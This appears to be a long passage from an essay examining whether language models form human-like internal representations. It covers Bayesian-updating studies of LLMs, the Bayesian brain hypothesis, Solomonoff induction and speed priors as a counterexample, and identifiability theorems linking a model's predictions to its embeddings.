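Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since their predictions change when someone reorders the examples. They measured how much higher the models' loss was than an exact Bayesian's. After 256 random 0s and 1s, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. For comparison, a perfect predictor's loss on a fair coin is one bit per flip.

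These extra losses are tiny, but almost any sensible method predicts well after 256 examples, so small samples are a better test. With few examples, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a simple count of past frequencies, which gives zero probability to anything that hasn't appeared yet. On a harder task, continuing a list of paired numbers, the smaller model's extra loss was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 bits after 100.

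### Bad priors or bad updates?

When a model's answer differs from the Bayesian one, the error could come from its prior or from the way it updates. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error mostly to the prior. Every model in the study favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Actual flips in the prompt shifted their estimates much more, although even 100 flips didn't remove the error completely.

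Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's bias halfway through, from 75% heads for 50 flips to 25% heads for the next 50. The models adapted faster than a Bayesian who assumes that the bias never changes. To make the Bayesian match the models, the researchers had to multiply the weight of all earlier flips by a number γ, below 1, each time a new flip arrived. With γ at 0.9, a flip ten places back counts 35% as much as the latest.

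Gupta and colleagues fitted γ separately to each model, which makes it easier to describe the behaviour as Bayesian. Giving older flips less weight is sensible for a learner who thinks coins can change and a mistake for one who knows they can't, so whether the models are making a mistake again depends on which hypotheses we attribute to them. The researchers claim only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are Bayesian.

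The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also found that performance improved with size across seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and that the models occasionally matched the exact posterior. In Gupta and colleagues' coin tests, size made little difference, and the largest Pythia model mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

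Reasoning in writing before answering seems to help far more. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes and experiments that no model could have read about. They put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, including the prior, without which there would be no correct posterior to compare the answers with. The models chose experiments, saw the results and reported how likely each of eight classes was. Without reasoning, their final probability for the true class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 matched the Bayesian. On a harder version that called for computer simulation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. When the researchers let it run code, it came close to the exact answer.

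This is impressive, but it's weak support for P3. A statistics student can also work through Bayes' rule on paper, but that doesn't tell us whether the student's brain learned to walk by Bayesian inference. Filbry and colleagues also found that models often gave contradictory probabilities for related events in separate conversations, which suggests that their answers didn't come from one stable set of beliefs. A stated probability also may not match anything inside the model, and *BASIL* (2025), another test of Bayesian updating, explicitly doesn't assume that it does.

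### Is training itself Bayesian?

Bayesian behaviour within a prompt isn't enough for Cannell's argument, because pretraining builds the model's internal representations. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, while a Bayesian would spread belief over many possible sets. But gradient descent could still act like a Bayesian on average, if repeated training runs produced each outcome with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

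*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes one way this might happen. Each step is noisy because it uses only a batch of the data, so with a constant step size the weights keep moving around a low point of the loss. With suitable settings, the distribution of these weights approximates a Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be close if the noise were equally strong in every direction and didn't change as the weights moved. Real networks generally don't meet these conditions.

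Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea directly. They trained a small network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run continued until the network got all 10,000 training images right, and the researchers then recorded how it labelled 100 new ones. All of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways to label those 100 images are compatible with a perfect score on the training images, but a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the runs.

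In the Bayesian comparison, the prior of a labelling was the chance that a network with random, untrained weights would produce it. The posterior came from an approximation that works well for wide networks. The same few tens of labellings dominated as in training, and the posterior of each was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under training. Tests on clothing images, film reviews and radar data gave broadly similar results.

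This is good evidence that gradient descent can be roughly Bayesian, at least for small networks on yes-or-no questions. Extending the result to language models would be a big step, and nobody can afford to train one a million times to check. Mingard and colleagues also treated two networks as the same if they gave the same labels, so the two adding machines would count as the same by this standard.

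Even if the result extends to language models, it may weaken Cannell's argument more than support it. Among labellings that fit the training data perfectly, Bayes' rule leaves the prior's relative probabilities unchanged. In these experiments, that prior came from the design of the untrained network. A brain has a very different design, so we would need some other reason to think its prior is similar.

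### The Bayesian brain and its critics

According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain tracks uncertainty and combines evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Some of the best evidence comes from perception. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by looking at it and touching it. A Bayesian without a strong prior would weight each sense in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. If the ridge looks 55 mm high, with errors of about 1 mm, and feels 53 mm high, with errors of about 2 mm, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the best estimate is 54.6 mm. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense separately. When they made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about as much as the formula predicts.

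Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested priors in 2004. Participants reached for a target while a display shifted the apparent position of their hand sideways, by an amount that varied around an average of 1 cm. The participants learned what shifts to expect, and relied on these expectations more when the display gave them a blurrier view of the hand. Both experiments are convincing because the researchers measured or set the quantities that a modeller could otherwise have chosen to fit the results.

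Many Bayesian models of the mind lack this safeguard. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that researchers often choose priors and other assumptions after seeing the data, which lets them fit almost any behaviour. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who ends up 90% confident in the claim would have updated correctly if their prior was 75%, as would someone who ends up 40% confident if their prior was about 18%. For any final confidence strictly between 0 and 100%, some prior makes the update correct.

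Defenders of Bayesian models reply that each model is testable even if the general framework isn't. For example, a second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, should move the person who was at 40% to 67%. A modeller who has already fixed the prior can't adjust it to fit a different answer, but can still change the hypotheses. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. This looks like the opposite of Bayesian inference, since a prior that large things are heavy should make the larger one feel heavier. But in 2016 Megan Peters and colleagues offered a Bayesian explanation, using hypotheses about the objects' relative densities. Their explanation may be right, but it shows how hard it is for an odd result to count against the general hypothesis.

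Even when behaviour fits a well-tested Bayesian model, we can't infer from the fit how the brain produces it. A brain could learn from feedback how much to trust sight and touch in different conditions, without representing any probabilities.

### What P3 adds to the argument

If brains and language models are both approximately Bayesian, Cannell has some reason to expect them to make similar predictions where both have seen plenty of similar evidence, as long as neither rules out what the other considers possible. He doesn't yet have a reason to expect similar internal models, since Ana and Ben can agree on every sum without ever agreeing about the machine. The Solomonoff inductor is also Bayesian, and its prior is spread over all computer programs.

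The argument would be much stronger if brains and networks had similar priors. P1 could support this, because people learn many of their expectations from a world and a culture that the training text describes, and a pretrained model may bring similar expectations to a new prompt. For example, the models that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads, as people do. Maya Bar-Hillel and colleagues reported in 2014 that about 80% of people who imagine a series of coin tosses start with heads. But a model has this sort of prior only after pretraining, and the prior that helps determine which internal model it learns is the one it has before training on any text.

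*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to make the comparison, at least for pretrained models. Researchers can fit Bayesian models to a language model's judgments, infer the priors that would explain them, and compare these with the priors inferred from people's judgments. Departures from Bayes' rule are also informative. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models misjudge probabilities much as people do. Shared mistakes are better evidence of likeness than shared correct answers, because any good predictor will approximate the right answer, but predictors can go wrong in many ways. But a model could have learned the mistakes from text written by people who made them.

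## The Solomonoff inductor as a counterexample

The critic's counterexample to Cannell's argument is a Bayesian learner that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff described it in the 1960s as a method for predicting any sequence that follows a rule.

### How the inductor predicts

The definition starts with a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. A program is a string of bits, and when U runs one it prints a sequence of 0s and 1s that may go on forever. The inductor gives each program p a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin for every bit.

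The total weight behind the observed bits x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The inductor then gives the next bit b a probability of

M(xb) / M(x),

where xb means x followed by b. This is a simple case of Bayes' rule. Each program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0, so updating removes the programs that got a bit wrong and rescales the weights of the rest.

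Suppose there were only three programs. A 3-bit program repeats 01, a 5-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s, and another 5-bit program repeats 0110. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32. If the data begin 0101, the program that repeats 0110 is ruled out because its third bit is 1. The other two have a total weight of M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. The shorter one prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1, so the probability of 0 is (4/32)/(5/32), or 0.8, and the probability of 1 is 0.2. If the fifth bit turns out to be 1, the shorter program is ruled out too, and the longer one has all the remaining weight even though its length gave it a lower starting weight.

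The real sum covers infinitely many programs. It also handles chance, because some programs turn random input bits into, say, tosses of a biased coin. Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted average of all the probability distributions that programs can generate this way.

The inductor learns quickly. Suppose a program of N bits generates the data. That program always matches the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−N). M(x) starts at no more than 1, and it more than halves every time the inductor gives the actual next bit a probability below one half. So the inductor makes fewer than N such predictions, however long the sequence is.

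*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for sources that involve chance. The inductor's error at each step is the squared difference between its probability and the true probability, summed over the two possible next bits. The expected total error over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the true distribution μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 693. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the inductor can be that far off at most about 35,000 times.

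These lengths depend on the choice of U. On another machine, the program that prints 0101 and then 1s might take three bits and the alternating program five, which would reverse the toy prediction to 0.2 and 0.8. This effect is limited because U can run programs written for another machine once it has read a translator. If the translators between two machines take at most c bits, the lengths of a source's shortest programs on them differ by at most c bits. Two inductors with different machines therefore converge to the same predictions on any source that a program can generate. But the theory gives no criterion for choosing U, and a 100-bit translator allows a hypothesis's weight to differ between machines by a factor of about 10³⁰ before any data arrive.

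No computer can calculate M. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can identify all of them. If a computer runs more and more programs for longer and longer, its total will rise towards M(x), but the computer can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

No computer can run the Solomonoff inductor, however clever the method. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that runs it on the bits so far and then prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor gets every bit wrong. But the program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the Solomonoff inductor would soon get the sequence right. The inductor therefore differs from every predictor that a computer can run, which includes language models and presumably brains.

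### Does the counterexample work?

The objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The Solomonoff inductor satisfies P1 to P3.
2. Its internal model is not human-like.
3. Therefore, satisfying P1 to P3 does not guarantee a human-like internal model.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

The inductor can satisfy the first premise (P1). The critic's version shares our data only in the loose sense that its data and ours come from the same world. But we could imagine giving it Llama 3's training text, or everything that reached one child's eyes and ears, and then it would satisfy P1 better than language models do.

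P2 needs a little interpretation, because the inductor has no weights to adjust and nobody trains it, but it is extremely good at the task P2 describes. The training task in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) is to predict sequences from sources drawn at random, with simpler sources more likely. A learner that minimized its average loss on this task would make the same predictions as the inductor. As for P3, the inductor carries out Bayesian inference exactly rather than approximating it.

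The inductor can't exist, but that doesn't matter if Cannell meant that P1 to P3 logically guarantee similar internal models. He more likely meant that real learners that satisfy P1 to P3 will probably develop similar models, and an impossible machine is poor evidence about real learners.

But we can build a small version of the counterexample. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, listed 177,591 small programs that print sequences made from three symbols and mixed their predictions in the same way. The simplest programs, which print one symbol forever, each take 3.58 bits and get a weight of 0.102. The most complex choose each symbol according to the previous two, take 20.43 bits and get a weight of less than one in a million. After 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, every program still in the mixture prints 0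 next, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1. A person given the same data and task would also expect 0, but probably from noticing the repetition, not from checking 177,591 programs. This example is too narrow to rule out that learners become more alike on richer data.

The second premise is less straightforward, because it isn't clear that the inductor has an internal model. M is a mathematical function that assigns a number to every string of bits. A function has no activity, so it has no internal representations in the sense used here. If the inductor is only this function, it lacks a human-like internal model simply because it has no internal model at all.

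The inductor's definition specifies only its predictions, so to give it internal workings we have to imagine a machine that calculates M. The critic imagined a hypercomputer, a fictional computer that can complete infinitely many steps, which might run every program and discard those that fail. Another fictional machine could look up M(x) in an infinite table, and it would equally be a Solomonoff inductor. This helps the critic, because the objection needs only one machine that satisfies P1 to P3 and works unlike a person, and both machines do.

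Whether the hypercomputer version is human-like depends on which of the four senses of "human-like" we use. Likeness in information is almost automatic, because any fact that a program could work out from the data is available somewhere in the machine. Likeness in geometry has no obvious meaning, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two states of infinitely many programs. The hypercomputer's algorithm is plainly unlike a person's, because a person considers only a few explanations at a time.

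### Cannell's replies

Cannell answered that full Solomonoff induction would produce something very human, because it "effectively recreates actual human brains". One way to predict human writing is to simulate a universe with people in it and read what they write. He compared sampling text from the inductor to reading text written by real people in universes close to ours.

A Solomonoff inductor could predict text by simulating our universe, but nobody has shown that it would. The simulating program has to contain the laws of physics, a starting state and the location of the text. That might take far fewer bits than storing trillions of words. But if chance events shaped human history, the program also has to specify how they turned out, which could take a vast number of bits. A program that contains detailed information about language but doesn't model atoms might then be shorter.

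The critic accepted that the inductor would simulate human brains but denied that this makes it human-like. People don't predict one another by exactly simulating each other's brains, even though predicting other people is arguably what we are best at. The inductor would also simulate many other things in full detail, which is nothing like how we think about the world.

A system can contain people who think without itself thinking as they do, and a country is an example. But Cannell's reply has more force than the critic allowed. If a simulated author writes the text, changing that author's beliefs would change the text as it would for a real author. The same kind of intervention distinguished the carrying machine from the rewritten table. The steps that produce the words would therefore be human, even though the steps that select the author would not.

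How much this matters for Bensinger's argument depends on where the plans come from. A simulated person would write the plan if someone has the inductor continue a document by a human planner, but not necessarily if someone draws plans at random, weighted by length, and keeps one that works. The critic thought the inductor was closer to the second case, and pointed out that a model can contain humans without those humans generating its plans. Cannell replied that preferring short plans is very different from preferring simple models of the world that then generate plans, and that only the latter preference matters for likeness to human thought. His distinction seems right, but it doesn't restore the inference from P1 to P3. His reply about simulated brains works only because people wrote the data, and an inductor that had seen only weather records would satisfy P2 and P3 equally well.

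The critic also suspected Cannell of implying that anything with a preference for simplicity would be aligned if it learned from human data. Cannell denied this, citing AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI combines a Solomonoff inductor with a reward function and a rule for choosing actions. For each possible course of action, it averages the total future reward over all programs consistent with its experience, weighting each program by 2^(−length). It then takes the course with the highest average. The critic had used the two names interchangeably, although a Solomonoff inductor does not choose actions.

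Cannell argued that all AIXI agents share one world model but can still have conflicting goals, and that such agents might end up killing each other. Suppose two AIXI agents face the toy sequence, and both give 0 a probability of 0.8. The first earns one point for correctly naming the next bit, so it names 0. The second earns one point for correctly naming a 0 and ten for correctly naming a 1. Naming 1 is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and naming 0 is worth 0.8, so the second agent names 1.

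Strictly, the agents' beliefs match only if they use the same universal machine and have had the same experiences, and agents that act differently soon have different experiences. Cannell is still right that similar world models don't guarantee similar aims, but that doesn't answer the counterexample. AIXI agents have similar world models because, by definition, they all do the same calculation with the same prior, and brains and language models don't.

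### Do limits on computation repair the argument?

The best repair is to add a premise that the inductor doesn't satisfy, namely that the learner has limited time and memory. Brains and language models both have these limits, so neither can run every program or simulate a universe atom by atom. Perhaps learners that satisfy P1 to P3 under these limits have to find the same shortcuts, such as thinking about people in terms of beliefs and desires.

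Speed priors are one way to make this precise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives a program p a weight of

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t,

where t is the number of steps it takes to print the data. In the toy case, suppose the 3-bit program needs 64 steps to print five bits and the surviving 5-bit program needs only 4. Their weights become 1/512 and 1/128. After rescaling, the probability of 0 falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so a limit on computation can reverse a prediction.

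A speed prior of this kind still penalizes slow programs only lightly. Dividing a program's weight by its running time t has the same effect as adding log₂ t bits to its length, so even a simulation that takes 10³⁰ steps is penalized by only about 100 bits. Saving two bits on each of 50 tokens would make up for that. Filan and colleagues proved that if a fast program prints the data, the share contributed by programs whose running time grows faster goes to zero in the long run. But a slow simulation that predicts better than any fast program could still outweigh the fast ones.

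Speed priors don't make the inductor practical for real systems either. Filan and colleagues showed that their speed prior predicts well when the source of the data is reasonably quick to compute. If such a source is also deterministic, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They also showed that a computer can calculate the prior, but not in polynomial time, so the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the data's length. The best method they gave takes doubly exponential time. A language model is much more limited, since it does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each position in a text.

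So the repair depends on whether brains and language models have similar limits. Both are limited to a similar number of steps in sequence. Neurons can fire at most a few hundred times a second and people recognise objects in a fraction of a second, so the brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps, and a large language model has about that many layers. But their memory limits differ. A model can access thousands of earlier tokens at once, almost word for word, whereas a person can keep only a few items in mind and has to rely on the gist. A model may therefore have no use for a shortcut that people need to save memory.

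Even similar limits on computation may not be enough to produce similar internal models. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, a problem that an exact Bayesian method can solve. On sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformer matched the exact method and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs performed best and the transformers failed. The networks had the same data and objective, and all had limited computation, but they behaved differently on sequences longer than those used in training. This difference presumably comes from their designs, and the design of a brain differs from both.

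Theory also gives a reason for doubt. Inductors with different universal machines eventually agree about any source that a program can generate, but different computable approximations to the inductor don't always agree. Limiting computation can therefore remove a guarantee of agreement rather than provide one.

Li and Teng show how far an approximation can go wrong. Suppose a sequence has an opening with a probability of one in a million under the ideal mixture. A predictor could copy the mixture except for the 10,000 predictions after that opening, which it replaces with coin tosses. Each coin toss adds at most one bit of expected loss, but the opening is so rare that the average total loss rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, which someone who checked only the average would hardly notice.

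This is a worst case, and Li and Teng don't claim that trained networks contain such gaps. But it means a brain and a language model could both come very close to the same ideal on average and still differ greatly in rare situations, such as the unfamiliar tasks that worried Bensinger. Limits on computation do rule out the inductor as a counterexample, since its computation is unlimited. To support the conclusion, Cannell would also need evidence that only a few designs meet the constraints, which his argument from Pareto efficiency lacked.

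### How closely do language models resemble the inductor?

Several researchers have suggested that language models are close to Solomonoff inductors. If they were, the counterexample would describe language models themselves, not just a logical possibility.

Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to build such a predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. In theory, a network that learned this task perfectly would make the same predictions as a Solomonoff inductor whose programs are limited in length and running time. This assumes that the network can represent the inductor's mixture of programs and that training finds it, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

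Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and output from longer programs was harder to predict. Since nobody can calculate the inductor's loss, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on it, calculated from the length of a shortened version of each program. All the networks had a loss below this limit, but the limit was loose. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. These results show that training can bring a network's predictions somewhat closer to the inductor's, but not whether the network makes them by mixing programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that their networks share the inductor's universality.

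Ordinary language models learn from human writing instead of random programs. In a one-week project, a theoretical computer scientist tested whether these models could predict the output of random programs anyway. He gave 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s to several sizes of GPT-2.

 

The GPT-2 models easily beat simple statistical methods that look only at the last few bits. A transformer trained specifically on such sequences did only slightly better than GPT-2. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, except perhaps on long sequences. The results fit the idea that language models approximate the inductor. But short random programs probably print a lot of simple repetition, so the models could also have done well because they had learned to continue repeated patterns in text. The project's author did not settle which explanation is right.

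*llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff* suggests that a language model and the inductor may have similar priors but different algorithms. The model may search a space of patterns that resembles the space of programs, in that simpler patterns take up exponentially more of it. But it would search that space in a completely different way from the inductor, which checks every point.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a much stronger claim, that ordinary training approximates the Solomonoff prior and next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their argument relies on arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to compress a text. If the model gives the text probability P, the compressed version takes about log₂(1/P) bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. They combine the compressed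 text with instructions for decoding it and a random seed for continuing it, and treat the result as a program that prints the text. They then add up the weights of these programs over all possible seeds and call the total M̄(x).

These programs are only some of the programs that print x, so M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). As training lowers the loss, the compressed text gets shorter and M̄(x) rises. Wan and Mei also calculate that M̄ gives each possible next token a probability proportional to the model's own. They conclude that the model's predictions approximate the inductor's.

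Zenil and colleagues reply that a total can rise without getting close to its upper limit. In the toy case, someone who knew only about the surviving 5-bit program would correctly work out that M(0101) is at least 1/32. But they would be certain that the next bit is 1, when the full mixture gives 1 a probability of only 0.2. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei explicitly assume in a later version of their argument that M̄ is close to M, which is what they need to show.

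The construction also seems to work for almost any predictor, since arithmetic coding can also use probabilities from a simple table of word pairs. Wan and Mei build the trained model into the universal machine, so its billions of weights don't count towards the length of any program. The translator between that machine and an ordinary one could then be billions of bits long, so the theory's guarantee that the choice of machine matters little would be almost useless in practice.

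Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models do not estimate Solomonoff induction. They point out that the cross-entropy loss contains no term for the length of programs. If a language model is biased toward simple explanations, the bias must come from its design, its data or how training searches for a solution. They accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, but they do not accept that the loss alone would make it do so.

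They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. On any sequence, a mixture that gives this method a prior weight of 0.10 does at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, worse than it in total. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst was 128 bits behind.

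The researchers chose the weight of 0.10, and a language model might reasonably give less weight to the idea that a list of digits has no pattern beyond its frequencies. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the simple method, as one would expect from a mixture that gave that method a weight between about 1 in 130 and 1 in 8,000. Those three may therefore behave like such a mixture on this task. Others kept falling further behind, which no mixture that includes the simple method could do.

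## What a model's predictions determine about its representations

The two adding machines give the same answers by different methods, so a machine's outputs don't generally determine what happens inside it. But language models are a much narrower class of machine. Most use the same formula to turn the activity of their last layer into probabilities, and researchers have proved how much these models' predictions determine about that layer.

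### From the last layer to probabilities

When a network has processed a text x, its last layer contains a list of M numbers, f(x). Papers on this topic call this list the text's embedding. The model also stores a list of M numbers for each token y, the token's unembedding g(y). To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product f(x)·g(y), also known as the token's logit. The probabilities are then

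p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where exp(s) means e^s and ∝ means "in proportion to". The model divides each exp(f(x)·g(y)) by their total over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one. This step is called the softmax.

Suppose M is 2 and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The first model embeds "She put the kettle on the" as (2, 1). The unembedding of "stove" in the table is (1, 0), so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The three tokens' scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

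We can build a second model by applying a matrix A to every embedding and the inverse transpose of A to every unembedding. A maps any pair (a, b) to (a + b, b), and its inverse transpose maps (a, b) to (a, b − a).

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the text | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Unembedding of "stove" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Unembedding of "hob" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding of "fire" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
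| Scores | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

The scores, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same for every text and every invertible matrix (one whose effect can be undone), because the change to the unembeddings exactly cancels the change to the embeddings. So predictions can't completely determine a model's embeddings.

### The identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that a model's predictions determine its embeddings up to an invertible linear map. Suppose two models of this form, with the same M, give every token the same probability after every text. Then, under a condition explained below, a single invertible matrix A turns the first model's embedding of each text into the second's.

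The proof is short. Divide the probability of "stove" by the probability of "fire". The totals cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

f(x)·(g(stove) − g(fire)),

which is 2 in both models. The same calculation for "hob" and "fire" gives 1. These are two equations for the two unknown numbers in the embedding, so anyone who knows the unembeddings can solve for it. Since the left-hand sides are equal in the two models, each embedding must be a linear function of the other.

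To find M numbers, we need M independent equations, so the diversity condition requires the differences between unembeddings to point in M independent directions. This takes at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually have more than enough tokens. For example, the smallest GPT-2 has embeddings of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

The theorem holds however the networks compute f, even if they have different numbers of layers or completely different designs. The proof shows that this supports Cannell less than it seems to. The embedding is little more than the model's log-probabilities written in different coordinates, so it's not surprising that equal predictions determine it. The theorem doesn't constrain the steps that lead to the embedding, so a network that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up sums in a table could end with exactly the same embeddings.

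Two models that make the same predictions can also differ in geometry, meaning which inputs are close together. Suppose the first model's embeddings of two other texts are (1, 2) and (3, 2). Both are 1.41 away from the kettle text at (2, 1). The second model makes the same predictions, but its embeddings of these texts are (3, 2) and (5, 2), which are 1 and 2.24 away from the kettle text at (3, 1). The second text is now more than twice as far from the kettle text as the first.

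Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, and if an observer can read a fact from one model's embedding with a weighted sum, they can do the same with the other's. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) studies patterns of this kind. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in every model with a given set of predictions or in none.

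Marconato and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the two models have the same M and meet the diversity condition. They showed that equal predictions still fix the part of the embedding that affects the scores, up to a linear map. The rest can differ. For example, suppose each embedding has an extra number, and every unembedding has a 0 in that position. The extra number never affects a score, so it could be anything, such as the day of the week the text was written.

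Roeder and colleagues tested their theory on the four published sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and looked for the linear maps that best matched one model's activity to another's. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers. That fits the theory, though the theorem doesn't strictly cover these models, because their predictions aren't identical and their embeddings differ in length. In separate tests on images, larger networks and networks trained on more data ended up with more similar representations.

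### When predictions are nearly equal

Two networks trained separately never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that even when two models' predictions are very close in KL divergence, their embeddings can be far from equivalent.

For example, a model might have four tokens whose unembeddings are arrows of length ρ, with "stove" pointing east, "hob" north, "table" west and "floor" south. It embeds each of four texts as an arrow of length 1 that points towards the token most likely to follow the text. In a second model, the arrows for "stove" and "hob" swap places, and each text's embedding moves with its token.

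For the text that points towards "stove", both models give "stove" a probability of 0.907 when ρ is 3. The two tokens at right angles to it get 0.045 each, and the opposite token gets 0.002. The opposite token is "table" in the first model and "floor" in the second, so their predictions differ only in the probabilities of these two unlikely words. The KL divergence between the predictions is 0.13 for this text and for each of the other three.

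If we lengthen the unembeddings without moving the embeddings, the models are almost certain of the most likely token at a ρ of 10, and the KL divergence is below 0.0005. But no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite, and the "stove" and "table" texts are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. They measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one model's embeddings are a linear map of the other's and 0 when they have no linear relation. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the correlation never exceeded 0.001.

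This happens because KL divergence weights each disagreement by how likely the token is. Two models can disagree enormously about which improbable tokens are least probable, with little effect on the KL divergence. The same is true of the cross-entropy loss. Nielsen and colleagues proved that when each input has only one correct label, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different embeddings.

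In human writing, though, both "stove" and "hob" often follow the kettle text, so a model has to get their relative probabilities right, which constrains where it can place their representations. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that many texts have only a few plausible next tokens, which leaves the representations of the other tokens much less constrained.

Their proof shows that such pairs of models exist, not that training tends to produce them. To see what happens in practice, the researchers repeatedly trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories, using embeddings of only two numbers. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

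This is a real example of equal performance with different representations, but the two networks' predictions weren't nearly equal. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, compared with 0.30 between the model and the text in the first kettle example. Representing ten categories in two dimensions probably also made the problem worse, since each category can have only a couple of close neighbours. In another experiment, on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Training large networks may therefore avoid the worst cases, but the loss alone doesn't explain why.

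### Measures of closeness that do work

We can get a guarantee back by comparing log-probabilities, so that disagreements about unlikely tokens count too. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that rescales two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the difference between them varies across texts and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, one measure of the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

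However, the dissimilarity measure has a natural scale of about 0 to 1, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the photograph networks, where M was 2, ε would have to be below 0.25, but the distance between the two networks was about 1.55. With embeddings as long as those of the smallest GPT-2, ε would have to be below 0.0007.

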